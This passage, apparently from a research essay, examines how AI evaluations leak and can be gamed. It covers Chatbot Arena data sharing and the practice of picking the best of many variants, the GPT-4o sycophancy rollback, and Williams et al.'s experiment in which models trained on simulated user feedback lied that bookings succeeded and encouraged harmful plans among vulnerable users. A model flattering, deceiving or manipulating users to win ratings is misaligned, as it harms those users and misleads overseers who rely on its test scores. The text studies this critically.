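Some of what the reward models memorized was specific to the dataset. In one dataset, they learned to recognize the style of particular chatbots and favored the chatbots that people usually preferred. In the other dataset, they did much worse on unseen pairs from less-educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. A developer who checks a reward model against its own training pairs would miss this weakness and might then use it to grade new chatbots.

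### Safe replies to familiar prompts

A model that has memorized a MATH problem must reproduce its one correct answer, whereas a safety prompt usually has many acceptable replies, including a refusal, a warning or a harmless alternative. To pass, a model only has to recognize the prompt and switch to one of these, so checks that look for recited text could miss this kind of learning. Raising the temperature may not expose it either, because a refusal is short and can be worded in many ways.

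Suppose a user asks the online shop's assistant for another customer's home address, and the assistant gives it. The developer finds the conversation in the logs and fine-tunes the model to refuse. When the developer replays the conversation, the new model refuses. But when another user says that a neighbor's kettle arrived without its lid and asks where to drop the lid off, the model gives out the address. The model has learned to refuse a certain kind of wording, so it passes the replayed test even though the privacy problem remains.

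A researcher could measure the effect of memorization by training one model on a set of safety prompts with safe replies, and training an otherwise identical model without them. Both models would then answer the original prompts and paraphrases of them. Suppose the first model fails on 1% of the originals and 5% of the paraphrases, while the second fails on 6% of each. The training would have cut failures by 5 percentage points on the originals but only 1 point on the paraphrases, so most of the apparent improvement would depend on the exact wording.

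No published study appears to have run this experiment with safety prompts. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young tested ten guardrails, which are separate models that screen requests for harmful content, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

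Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts. This is possible, but the new prompts were not paraphrases of the public ones, and many of them presented harmful requests as academic research or business tasks, which may be harder to recognize. Young also had no version of the guardrails known to have been trained without the public prompts, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

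Studies that reword safety prompts have had mixed results. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested models on translated prompts from two safety collections, and paraphrasing made harmful requests more likely to succeed on WildGuard but not on HarmBench. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that models' refusals on public safety sets depended heavily on obvious trigger words. A model could have learned to rely on those words from general safety training without seeing the test prompts.

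The comparison with a clean model is essential because rewording a question can change a model's answer even when nothing has leaked. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer a question correctly but fail on a paraphrase, and that the reverse happens in many other cases. A drop in accuracy on paraphrases is therefore weak evidence of memorization on its own. A developer can train a clean model, but outsiders usually cannot.

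### Inferring training data from a model's outputs

Outsiders can try to work out from a model's behavior whether it trained on an item, a technique called membership inference. The most convincing evidence is the model reciting the item outright. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave base models (models that have only been pretrained) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in one solution. Counting every recited item as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. This correction is probably too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems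 anyway.

A model's failure to recite test items is much harder to interpret. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) and 100 functions from a vulnerability dataset, and no model could complete any of them. The team thinks the models are unlikely to have trained on the dataset, but a model can learn from an item it cannot recite.

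Other methods look for weaker signs. A simple one measures how probable a model finds a text, since training on a text makes it more probable. Common phrases and standard code are probable anyway, so this method produces many false alarms. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, use a more elaborate approach for programming benchmarks:

1. They fine-tune a second model, called a shadow model, on some of the benchmark's problems and hold back others.
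2. The shadow model writes code for both groups. The researchers record how probable it finds its code, whether the code passes the benchmark's tests, and how closely it resembles the official solution.
3. They train a classifier to tell from these features which problems the shadow model had seen.
4. They apply the classifier to the output of the model under investigation.

The team tried this on StarCoder-7B, a code model whose pretraining data was known to contain 108 problems from the APPS benchmark. They mixed these with a comparison group of 108 other APPS problems. Depending on the shadow model, the classifier found 65% to 69% of the leaked problems (its recall), and 59% to 64% of the problems it flagged were known leaks (its precision). The true precision may be higher, because the comparison group could contain leaks that nobody has found.

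Half the problems in this trial were leaked, so precision was higher than it would be in many real tests. If the comparison problems were all clean, a recall of 67% and a precision of 62% mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 41% of clean items. At those rates, in a test of 10,000 logged prompts, 500 of which had leaked, it would catch 335 leaks and wrongly flag about 3,900 clean prompts. Only about 8% of the flagged prompts would be leaks. Dropping all of them would remove about two-fifths of the test and leave 165 leaked prompts in it.

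Memorization would probably be harder to detect in chat logs than in code, because a conversation usually has no official solution to compare with and no tests to run, and the classifier relies on these for several of its main clues. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it rewards a model's own answers instead of making a given text more probable. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately included test items in reinforcement learning and found that standard detectors did little better than guessing.

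One method asks a model to solve a problem and then to solve it another way. If the model's uncertainty rises and falls in a similar pattern both times, the model may be repeating a solution path that earned rewards in training. On two 7-billion-parameter models, the method gave a leaked item a higher score than a clean one 70% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method may help detect signs of a leak across a whole benchmark, but it is far too unreliable to determine whether a model trained on a particular conversation. *LaRA* (2026) instead looks for traces of a leak in a model's internal layers, which requires access to the model itself.

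Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning after a leak weakens the signals that most detectors use, although much of the inflated score remains. A negative result from an outside check is therefore poor evidence that a test is clean. Zhao and colleagues could calculate their error rates on StarCoder only because earlier researchers had compared its training data with the benchmark and identified the 108 leaked problems. A developer with complete training records can search them directly for a test conversation.

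## Chatbot Arena: training on the data that ranks the models

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by users' votes. Developers receive many of the prompts that users send to their models there and can train on them before the next month's users vote. Searching the training records for test conversations would miss much of this leakage, because most of the next month's prompts will be new but will come from similar people asking similar questions.

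### How votes become a ranking

University researchers launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and now call it Arena. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models, labeled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names prevents people from judging a model by its reputation.

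Simply counting wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of their matches. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The site finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts each strength, β, into a score with the formula 1,000 + 173.7 × β. Two models with equal scores should each win half of their battles against each other, while a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%.

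### Who receives the data

A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt sent to that model, because its servers produce the answers. The site shares votes separately, and under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which has since been replaced, developers testing an unreleased model could get up to 20% of the votes on it. The operators have always been open that developers may use the data for training. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, provides for sharing conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers "to help them improve their models".

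The more battles a developer's models appear in, the more data the developer receives. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used battle counts to estimate each developer's share. Google's models accounted for an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's for 20.4%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open-source licenses accounted for 8.9%. Like Balloccu and colleagues' count of leaked benchmark questions, these figures measure exposure and do not show that anyone trained on the data.

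Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site. They began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its commercial rivals. They found that on some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in about 34% of the battles they sampled, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. These daily rates are rough because each comes from only 100 to 200 battles. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, most of them without an announcement. Developers could also get more data by entering more test versions. When Cohere went from one version to three, it collected more than three times as many prompts.

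LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies submit more models because they develop more. It also objected to the study's figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the study counts open-weight models such as Meta's Llama in a separate category. The study's two categories add up to 38.6%.

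### Repeated prompts and familiar users

To find out how often users repeat prompts, Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word, or 9% including near-duplicates.

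These repeats are item overlap, and they probably have a modest effect on the ranking. Suppose a developer has trained on 9% of next month's prompts, and its model wins 70% of battles on those prompts and 50% of the rest against an equally good rival. Its overall win rate would be 51.8%, which is worth about 12 points. Overlap could be higher for a developer that has collected prompts for many months, or lower for one whose models rarely appear.

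Training on data from the site that ranks the models gives the developer an advantage even on prompts nobody has sent before, because the site attracts some kinds of prompts more than others. Its users include many programmers, who like to ask puzzles, math problems and questions such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. The site also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out most work on long documents.

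The mix of prompts changes over time, and recent data helps a developer train for the current mix. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A developer that noticed the growing number of Russian prompts could add Russian text to its training data without using any Arena conversations. It could also write artificial prompts in the style of recent ones. In either case, a search for test conversations in the training data would find nothing.

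### Fine-tuning on Arena conversations

Singh and colleagues then measured how much a model gains from this kind of data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% (about 116,000) of the training examples, and Cohere's usual fine-tuning data made up the rest.

They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts taken from the site. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

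| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112% according to the paper's abstract. Accuracy on MMLU did not improve or clearly get worse, as the copy with the most Arena data scored 0.6 points below the one with none.

Overlap between the training examples and the test prompts is unlikely to explain the gain alone. The paper does not describe a search for ArenaHard prompts among the training examples, so some may have been there. But if 9% of the test prompts were there, the same share as between December and January, and the model won on all of them, its win rate would have risen from 23.5% to only about 30%. Reaching 49.9% this way would have required training on more than a third of the test prompts and winning on all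 of them. Most of the gain therefore probably came from learning about the kind of prompt and the kind of answer that does well. If the training answers came from stronger models, imitating them may also have helped.

LMArena says the 112% figure does not apply to its leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the site's rankings. That correlation comes from comparing many different models, and it might not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it does not measure how many points a model would gain in live voting.

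### Whether fitting the voters is overfitting

Singh and colleagues call these gains overfitting because they appeared on ArenaHard but not on MMLU. MMLU is a weak test of overfitting here, because a model can learn to explain things more clearly or follow instructions better without getting more of MMLU's exam questions right. People who don't use Chatbot Arena might also prefer the model's new answers.

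The operators think a model should fit its users. In an introduction to the site, LMArena argued that models can't memorize a test that keeps changing, and that each one "just has to be better, in the eyes of the community". The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people. On this view, a company that trains on Arena prompts is doing ordinary product development, as OpenAI was with its moderation classifier.

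This is a good reply for anyone who wants a chatbot for people like the site's voters. If training on Arena data makes a model better for those voters, its higher score is correct. The score is much less useful to a hospital that wants to summarize long patient records, since the site's users rarely vote on anything similar. It is also hard for a researcher comparing companies' training methods to interpret, because one company may have had more Arena data.

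Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how far a company could tune a model to voters' preferences. Meta had entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which ranked highly. Chatbot Arena's operators said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version performed significantly worse on the site, according to The Decoder, and anyone who chose it because of Maverick's ranking would have been using a different model from the one ranked.

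A blind vote among people who do not use the site, on prompts from their own work, would be a better test than MMLU. If they also preferred the copy trained on 70% Arena data, the operators would be right that the training had made it generally more useful. If they had no preference, the gain would be specific to the site. The votes could still be a poor guide to quality, and that risk grows when a developer uses them directly as a training reward.

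### The best of 27 variants

Even a developer that never trains on Arena data can use the site to choose between versions of a model. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled 5,864 battles and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Models sometimes answer incorrectly, so the counts are approximate. Meta had another 16 variants on the image leaderboard. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta then publicly entered one model, which took second place.

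Choosing the highest of many scores causes selection leakage. To see how much, suppose all 27 variants are equally good. If each fights n battles against equal opponents, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is:

standard error ≈ 347 / √n

With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6.3 points. If the 27 variants' errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 2.0 standard errors, or about 13 points, above the truth. With 1,000 votes, the minimum under the site's current policy, it would be about 22 points above the truth.

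Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, which estimates the expected error for N variants as the standard error times √(2 ln N). This is accurate only for very large N. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, it gives 17.7 points, while the exact figure is about 14. LMArena's simulation gave about 11. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the size of the effect of chance, which is small, since a 13-point lead means winning 51.8% of battles instead of half. The site also accounts for the uncertainty of scores when it assigns ranks.

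The researchers and the operators disagree much more about variants that differ in quality. In the paper's main simulation, testing 20 variants raises the score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives 100 points for 10 variants. The operators object in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. They also argue that choosing a better variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark, and that only the part of the gain due to chance is an error.

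This distinction is correct, and we can estimate both parts for Meta's 27 variants. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an example. With 3,000 votes each, the winner will on average score about 42 points above the average variant. About 4 of these points are luck, and the other 38 reflect a real advantage. Luck contributes less than it does with identical variants because real differences largely decide which variant wins.

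However, those 38 points are an advantage with Arena voters. The developer has fitted the model to those voters by choosing among variants instead of by training, and the gain may not carry over to other people. A company that can test only one variant doesn't get this gain, even if its models are better on average.

Cohere entered the same 8-billion-parameter model on the live site twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that a difference this small is within the margin of error. This is true, but a developer who could publish only the higher score would still benefit from the error. Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

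### What the operators changed

The simplest remedy for a lucky score is to collect new votes after the developer has chosen a variant. The operators argue that the error soon disappears because the site keeps collecting votes, but how soon depends on whether the old votes still count. If a variant has a 13-point error after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will halve the error, while discarding the old votes would remove it at once. The site can discard old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which does not give the reason.

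Since September 2025, if the site first tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after its release. The operators first proposed a narrower rule that would have applied only to developers testing more than 10 models at once and required 2,000 new votes. The current policy covers every anonymously tested model but has no stated vote threshold.

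Arena also started a public list of retired models in June 2025, and in July it promised to publish all the votes behind its main rankings. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it has retested the model. This rule directly addresses the problem with Llama 4.

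The operators did not adopt two of the study's main recommendations. Singh and colleagues wanted every tested variant's score to stay public and the number of variants to be strictly limited, for example to three at a time. Developers may still test as many variants as the site has capacity for, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. They also still receive conversation data from these tests.

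### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

A developer can't always collect new conversations for every comparison, so selection leakage can build up over repeated tests on the same fixed set of logs. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website that shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data and keeps another part private. One model scored 0.856 on the public part but only 0.832 on the private part. Another scored 0.860 on the private part but had a mediocre public score, so a team choosing by public score would have rejected the better model.

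Two methods from 2015 reduce this problem by limiting what each test result reveals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a set of data that the developer can examine freely and a held-out set that only the algorithm can read. It works as follows:

1. The developer asks for an average, such as the failure rate of a new version of the shop assistant.
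2. The algorithm calculates the average on both sets.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some random noise, it returns the figure from the open set.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 percentage points. If a version fails on 0.9% of the open prompts and 1.0% of the held-out ones, the developer sees 0.9% and learns almost nothing about the held-out set. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 1.0%, the developer sees a figure near 1.0% and knows that the version was fitted too closely to the open set.

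With a large enough held-out set, the answers are very likely to stay close to the true averages, even when each question depends on earlier answers. The proof relies on differential privacy, a method for limiting how much any one record can affect a result. The number of held-out records needed grows roughly with the square root of the budget but only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so asking many more questions requires few extra records as long as the two sets agree.

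The main drawback is lost precision. A threshold of 0.3 points is too coarse for a safety failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and a lower threshold requires many more records. If the developer fine-tuned the model on the open set, results on the two sets will often disagree, which uses up the budget. A separate set of logs that the developer uses for everyday checks but not for fine-tuning would work better as the open set.

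*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method designed for competitions. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the same participant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. In the earlier example of twenty equally good models, the luckiest had a measured failure rate of about 0.8%, although its true rate was 1%. If the first model measured 1.0% and the margin is 0.25 percentage points, the developer will keep seeing 1.0%. The drawback is that a version with a true failure rate of 0.8% would probably go unnoticed too.

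Blum and Hardt proved that under the Ladder, each participant's best published score stays close to the true quality of its best submission, even if the participant uses earlier results to design later entries. The Ladder gives no such guarantee for the other submissions, whose scores it never reveals. It worked well on real entries from a Kaggle competition. Neither method helps when developers can read the test data, as they can on Arena, or when the test data comes from a different group of users than the one that matters.

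The Ladder's guarantee can require a very large test. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts one participant holds. With a single account, keeping the error below 1 percentage point takes on the order of a million items, compared with about 10,000 for testing one model once. These are worst-case figures that leave out constants. If a developer entered 27 variants under 27 unconnected names, the test would need to be 27 times larger. An operator who knows the variants belong to the same company can avoid this by counting them as one participant.

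## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings as both reward and launch test

On Chatbot Arena, developers can tailor a model to voters' preferences without using the votes as a training reward. OpenAI used ratings more directly in April 2025, when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also looked at the same kind of ratings when deciding whether to release the update. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

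### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, explains how the company updates ChatGPT. After fine-tuning, it applies reinforcement learning with several rewards, based on criteria such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The weight on each reward shapes the finished model. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

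OpenAI then ran four kinds of checks. Offline tests used fixed sets of prompts to measure math, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause. Experts tried the model by hand. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test to compare it with the old one. The company scores such tests on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

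The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had published guidelines against sycophancy in its models, but its launch process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had built many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. According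 to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the internal warning may have been more specific than the company's account suggests.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

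### What OpenAI blames

OpenAI's early assessment was that a combination of changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs reward had probably made this worse, because users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. Memory also seemed to increase sycophancy in some cases. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the week of the rollback, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

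OpenAI does not describe any failure to keep training logs separate from test logs. The A/B test conversations took place after the model had been trained, so it could not have learned from them. Some people may have rated answers in both the training data and the test, but the test could have missed the fault even if nobody had done both.

It is hard to say how much the thumbs reward contributed, because OpenAI's account includes no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without it. Sam Altman said the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, so part of the problem predated the April update. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks the thumbs reward was probably too easy to over-optimize. He also says the new model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. In that case,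 the A/B test may have measured users' immediate preferences quite accurately.

### How shared ratings hide a fault

Suppose users give more thumbs-ups to clear answers and to answers that agree with them. A reward model trained on these ratings will learn to favor both clarity and agreement. Reinforcement learning against that reward model then makes the chatbot clearer, more agreeable, or both. Agreement may be easier to increase, because agreeing requires no new knowledge. When the developer runs an A/B test, the users in it also like agreement, so the thumbs-up rate rises and the developer counts the whole rise as an improvement.

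For example, suppose people ask a chatbot to comment on business plans that all have a serious flaw. An unclear reply that points out the flaw gets a thumbs-up from 30% of the users who rate it. Making the reply clear adds 30 percentage points, and approving the plan instead of pointing out the flaw adds 20. The developer trains a new model on these ratings.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
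| Clear replies | 80% | 82% |
| Replies that approve the flawed plan | 30% | 54% |
| Replies that point out the flaw | 70% | 46% |
| Thumbs-up rate | 60% | 65.4% |

The thumbs-up rate rises by 5.4 points, of which 0.6 come from clearer writing and 4.8 from approving more flawed plans.

Now suppose the training ratings came from a million users in March, and the A/B test takes place in April with 100,000 different users, half on each model, so the training and test data share no users or conversations. The new model still wins, because the April users have the same tastes as the March users. If each April user rates one reply, the margin of error is well under one point, so the developer can be confident that the new model earns more thumbs-ups. But reviewers who checked whether each reply mentioned the flaw would see the score fall from 70% to 46%.

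### How far training can raise agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences increases agreement with false beliefs. They start from the standard goal of earning as much reward as possible while staying close to the original model. For any given prompt, the ideal result of this training is:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

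Here β measures how strongly training favors high rewards. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies get the same reward and all correcting replies get the same lower one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two rewards. The old model in the example approved 30% of flawed plans, or odds of 30 to 70. If β × gap is 1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 and the new model approves 54%, as in the table. Doubling β with the same gap raises this to 76%.

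In practice, rewards vary within each group of replies, so agreement rises exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. When optimization is weak (small β), this happens if agreeing replies have the higher average reward. When it is strong (large β), a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the others. A developer could therefore confirm that the reward model prefers corrections on average and still end up with a more sycophantic chatbot.

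The effect is small when the original model almost never agrees with the false belief. If it agrees 1% of the time, the push that raised 30% to 54% raises this rate only to 2.7%. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement and that this changed the trained model's behavior in every configuration they considered. They also derived a penalty on agreement that prevents the increase while otherwise changing the result of training as little as possible. To use it, a developer needs a reliable way to recognize when a user's belief is false.

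### Whether people really reward agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three public datasets of people's choices between chatbot replies. For each dataset, it measured how often people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points for HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena votes, and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, which had annotators in five countries.

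Preferring agreement does no harm when the user is right, and many of the positive differences came from those cases. The datasets diverged most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For those claims, the difference was 23.4 points among Arena voters and −2.3 points among Community Alignment's annotators, who slightly preferred replies that agreed less. The prompts and replies also differed between the datasets, so the choice of judges may explain only part of the gap.

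The AI researcher John Schulman, whom Lambert quotes, thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. With thumbs ratings, the user always does both. Someone asking about their own business plan has a stake in the answer that an outside reviewer lacks.

Other evidence suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning and before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. A developer who stopped training on ratings would therefore probably still have a sycophantic model. However, the thumbs reward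 may still have made the GPT-4o update more sycophantic than the version before it.

Removing the worst examples from preference data may not help much either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Its preference data contained no overt examples of sycophantic agreement, but a model could still pick up the behavior if a sycophantic model had written the preferred answers. Training on the subset of data that should have increased sycophancy most had little more effect than training on a random subset. The influence was spread too thinly across the dataset for a filter to isolate it.

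### The 2024 experiment with simulated users

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had demonstrated a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The team retrained Llama on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

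The researchers tested four settings where they expected trouble: therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions. In the booking setting, the tool failed and users tended to react badly when told, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, users said they wanted to do things such as take drugs or commit violence, and they rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

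At first, every simulated user could be manipulated into rewarding harmful replies. The team then reduced the share of such users in the therapy setting to 2%. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions, encouraged their harmful plans, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or overly dependent, but the model still behaved this way when the team removed that hint.

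Standard public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. Even when all the users could be manipulated, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users could be manipulated, the differences disappeared. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with manipulable users, so even very bad behavior toward them would have little effect on the average score.

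Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the models' safety scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of making one.

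The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how common the problem is among real users, because the researchers chose the situations and how the simulated users responded. The problem also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Benefits and failures with live users at Meta

Meta's studies used feedback from real users. Han and colleagues trained two versions of a chatbot to earn Love Reactions. The stronger version drew 28% more of them, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The milder version, which gave the reaction a third as much weight, drew 9.7% more, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The team saw no obvious reward hacking (earning reward through a trick instead of a better answer) in the milder version, although both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A small weight on user reactions may therefore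 please users with only a modest loss of helpfulness. However, the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so its score could not show whether the chatbot had become less accurate.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports larger benefits from Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The best result was a 19.4% rise in engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage with the product. Over seven successive versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. However, trained annotators provided the main reward, and signals from users played a supporting role. Engagement is also a business goal, and it is weak evidence of whether the conversations were good for people.

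Version 12, the one clear failure, is an example of a test that shared its signal with training. The team kept the conversations for offline tests completely separate from those for training, but it used its reward models for both. On user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. A second comparison, on conversations from Meta's internal testing, had favored version 12 only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a large gap between the two scores as a warning and tries to keep both below 65%.

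Nie and colleagues also found that users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore gives flattery higher scores. They used such models only to help rank candidate answers for fine-tuning, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

### Judges outside the reward

The most direct remedy is a launch test in which people who did not write the prompts judge the replies by a criterion that is not part of the reward. For the business plans, these reviewers would check whether each reply mentioned the plan's flaw. They would need enough expertise to find the flaw themselves, and the developer would need permission to show them real conversations.

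OpenAI already had expert testers as outside judges, but it followed the A/B results over their judgment. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block launches based on testers' judgments even when A/B results look good. But experts can try only a small number of conversations, and their feeling that something is off is hard to weigh against data from thousands of users.

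An AI judge can read far more, but it may share the users' bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge and varied how much the judge's instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasis agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those without it. The effect was modest, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to cause it. Still, a developer who writes "be supportive" into both the reward and the launch test recreates the shared signal, even without thumbs ratings.

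The reviewers' scores can also become less independent if a developer adds them to the reward, or causes selection leakage by using them to choose among dozens of candidates. The developer then needs new reviewers or a new criterion for the final test.

### Delayed outcomes

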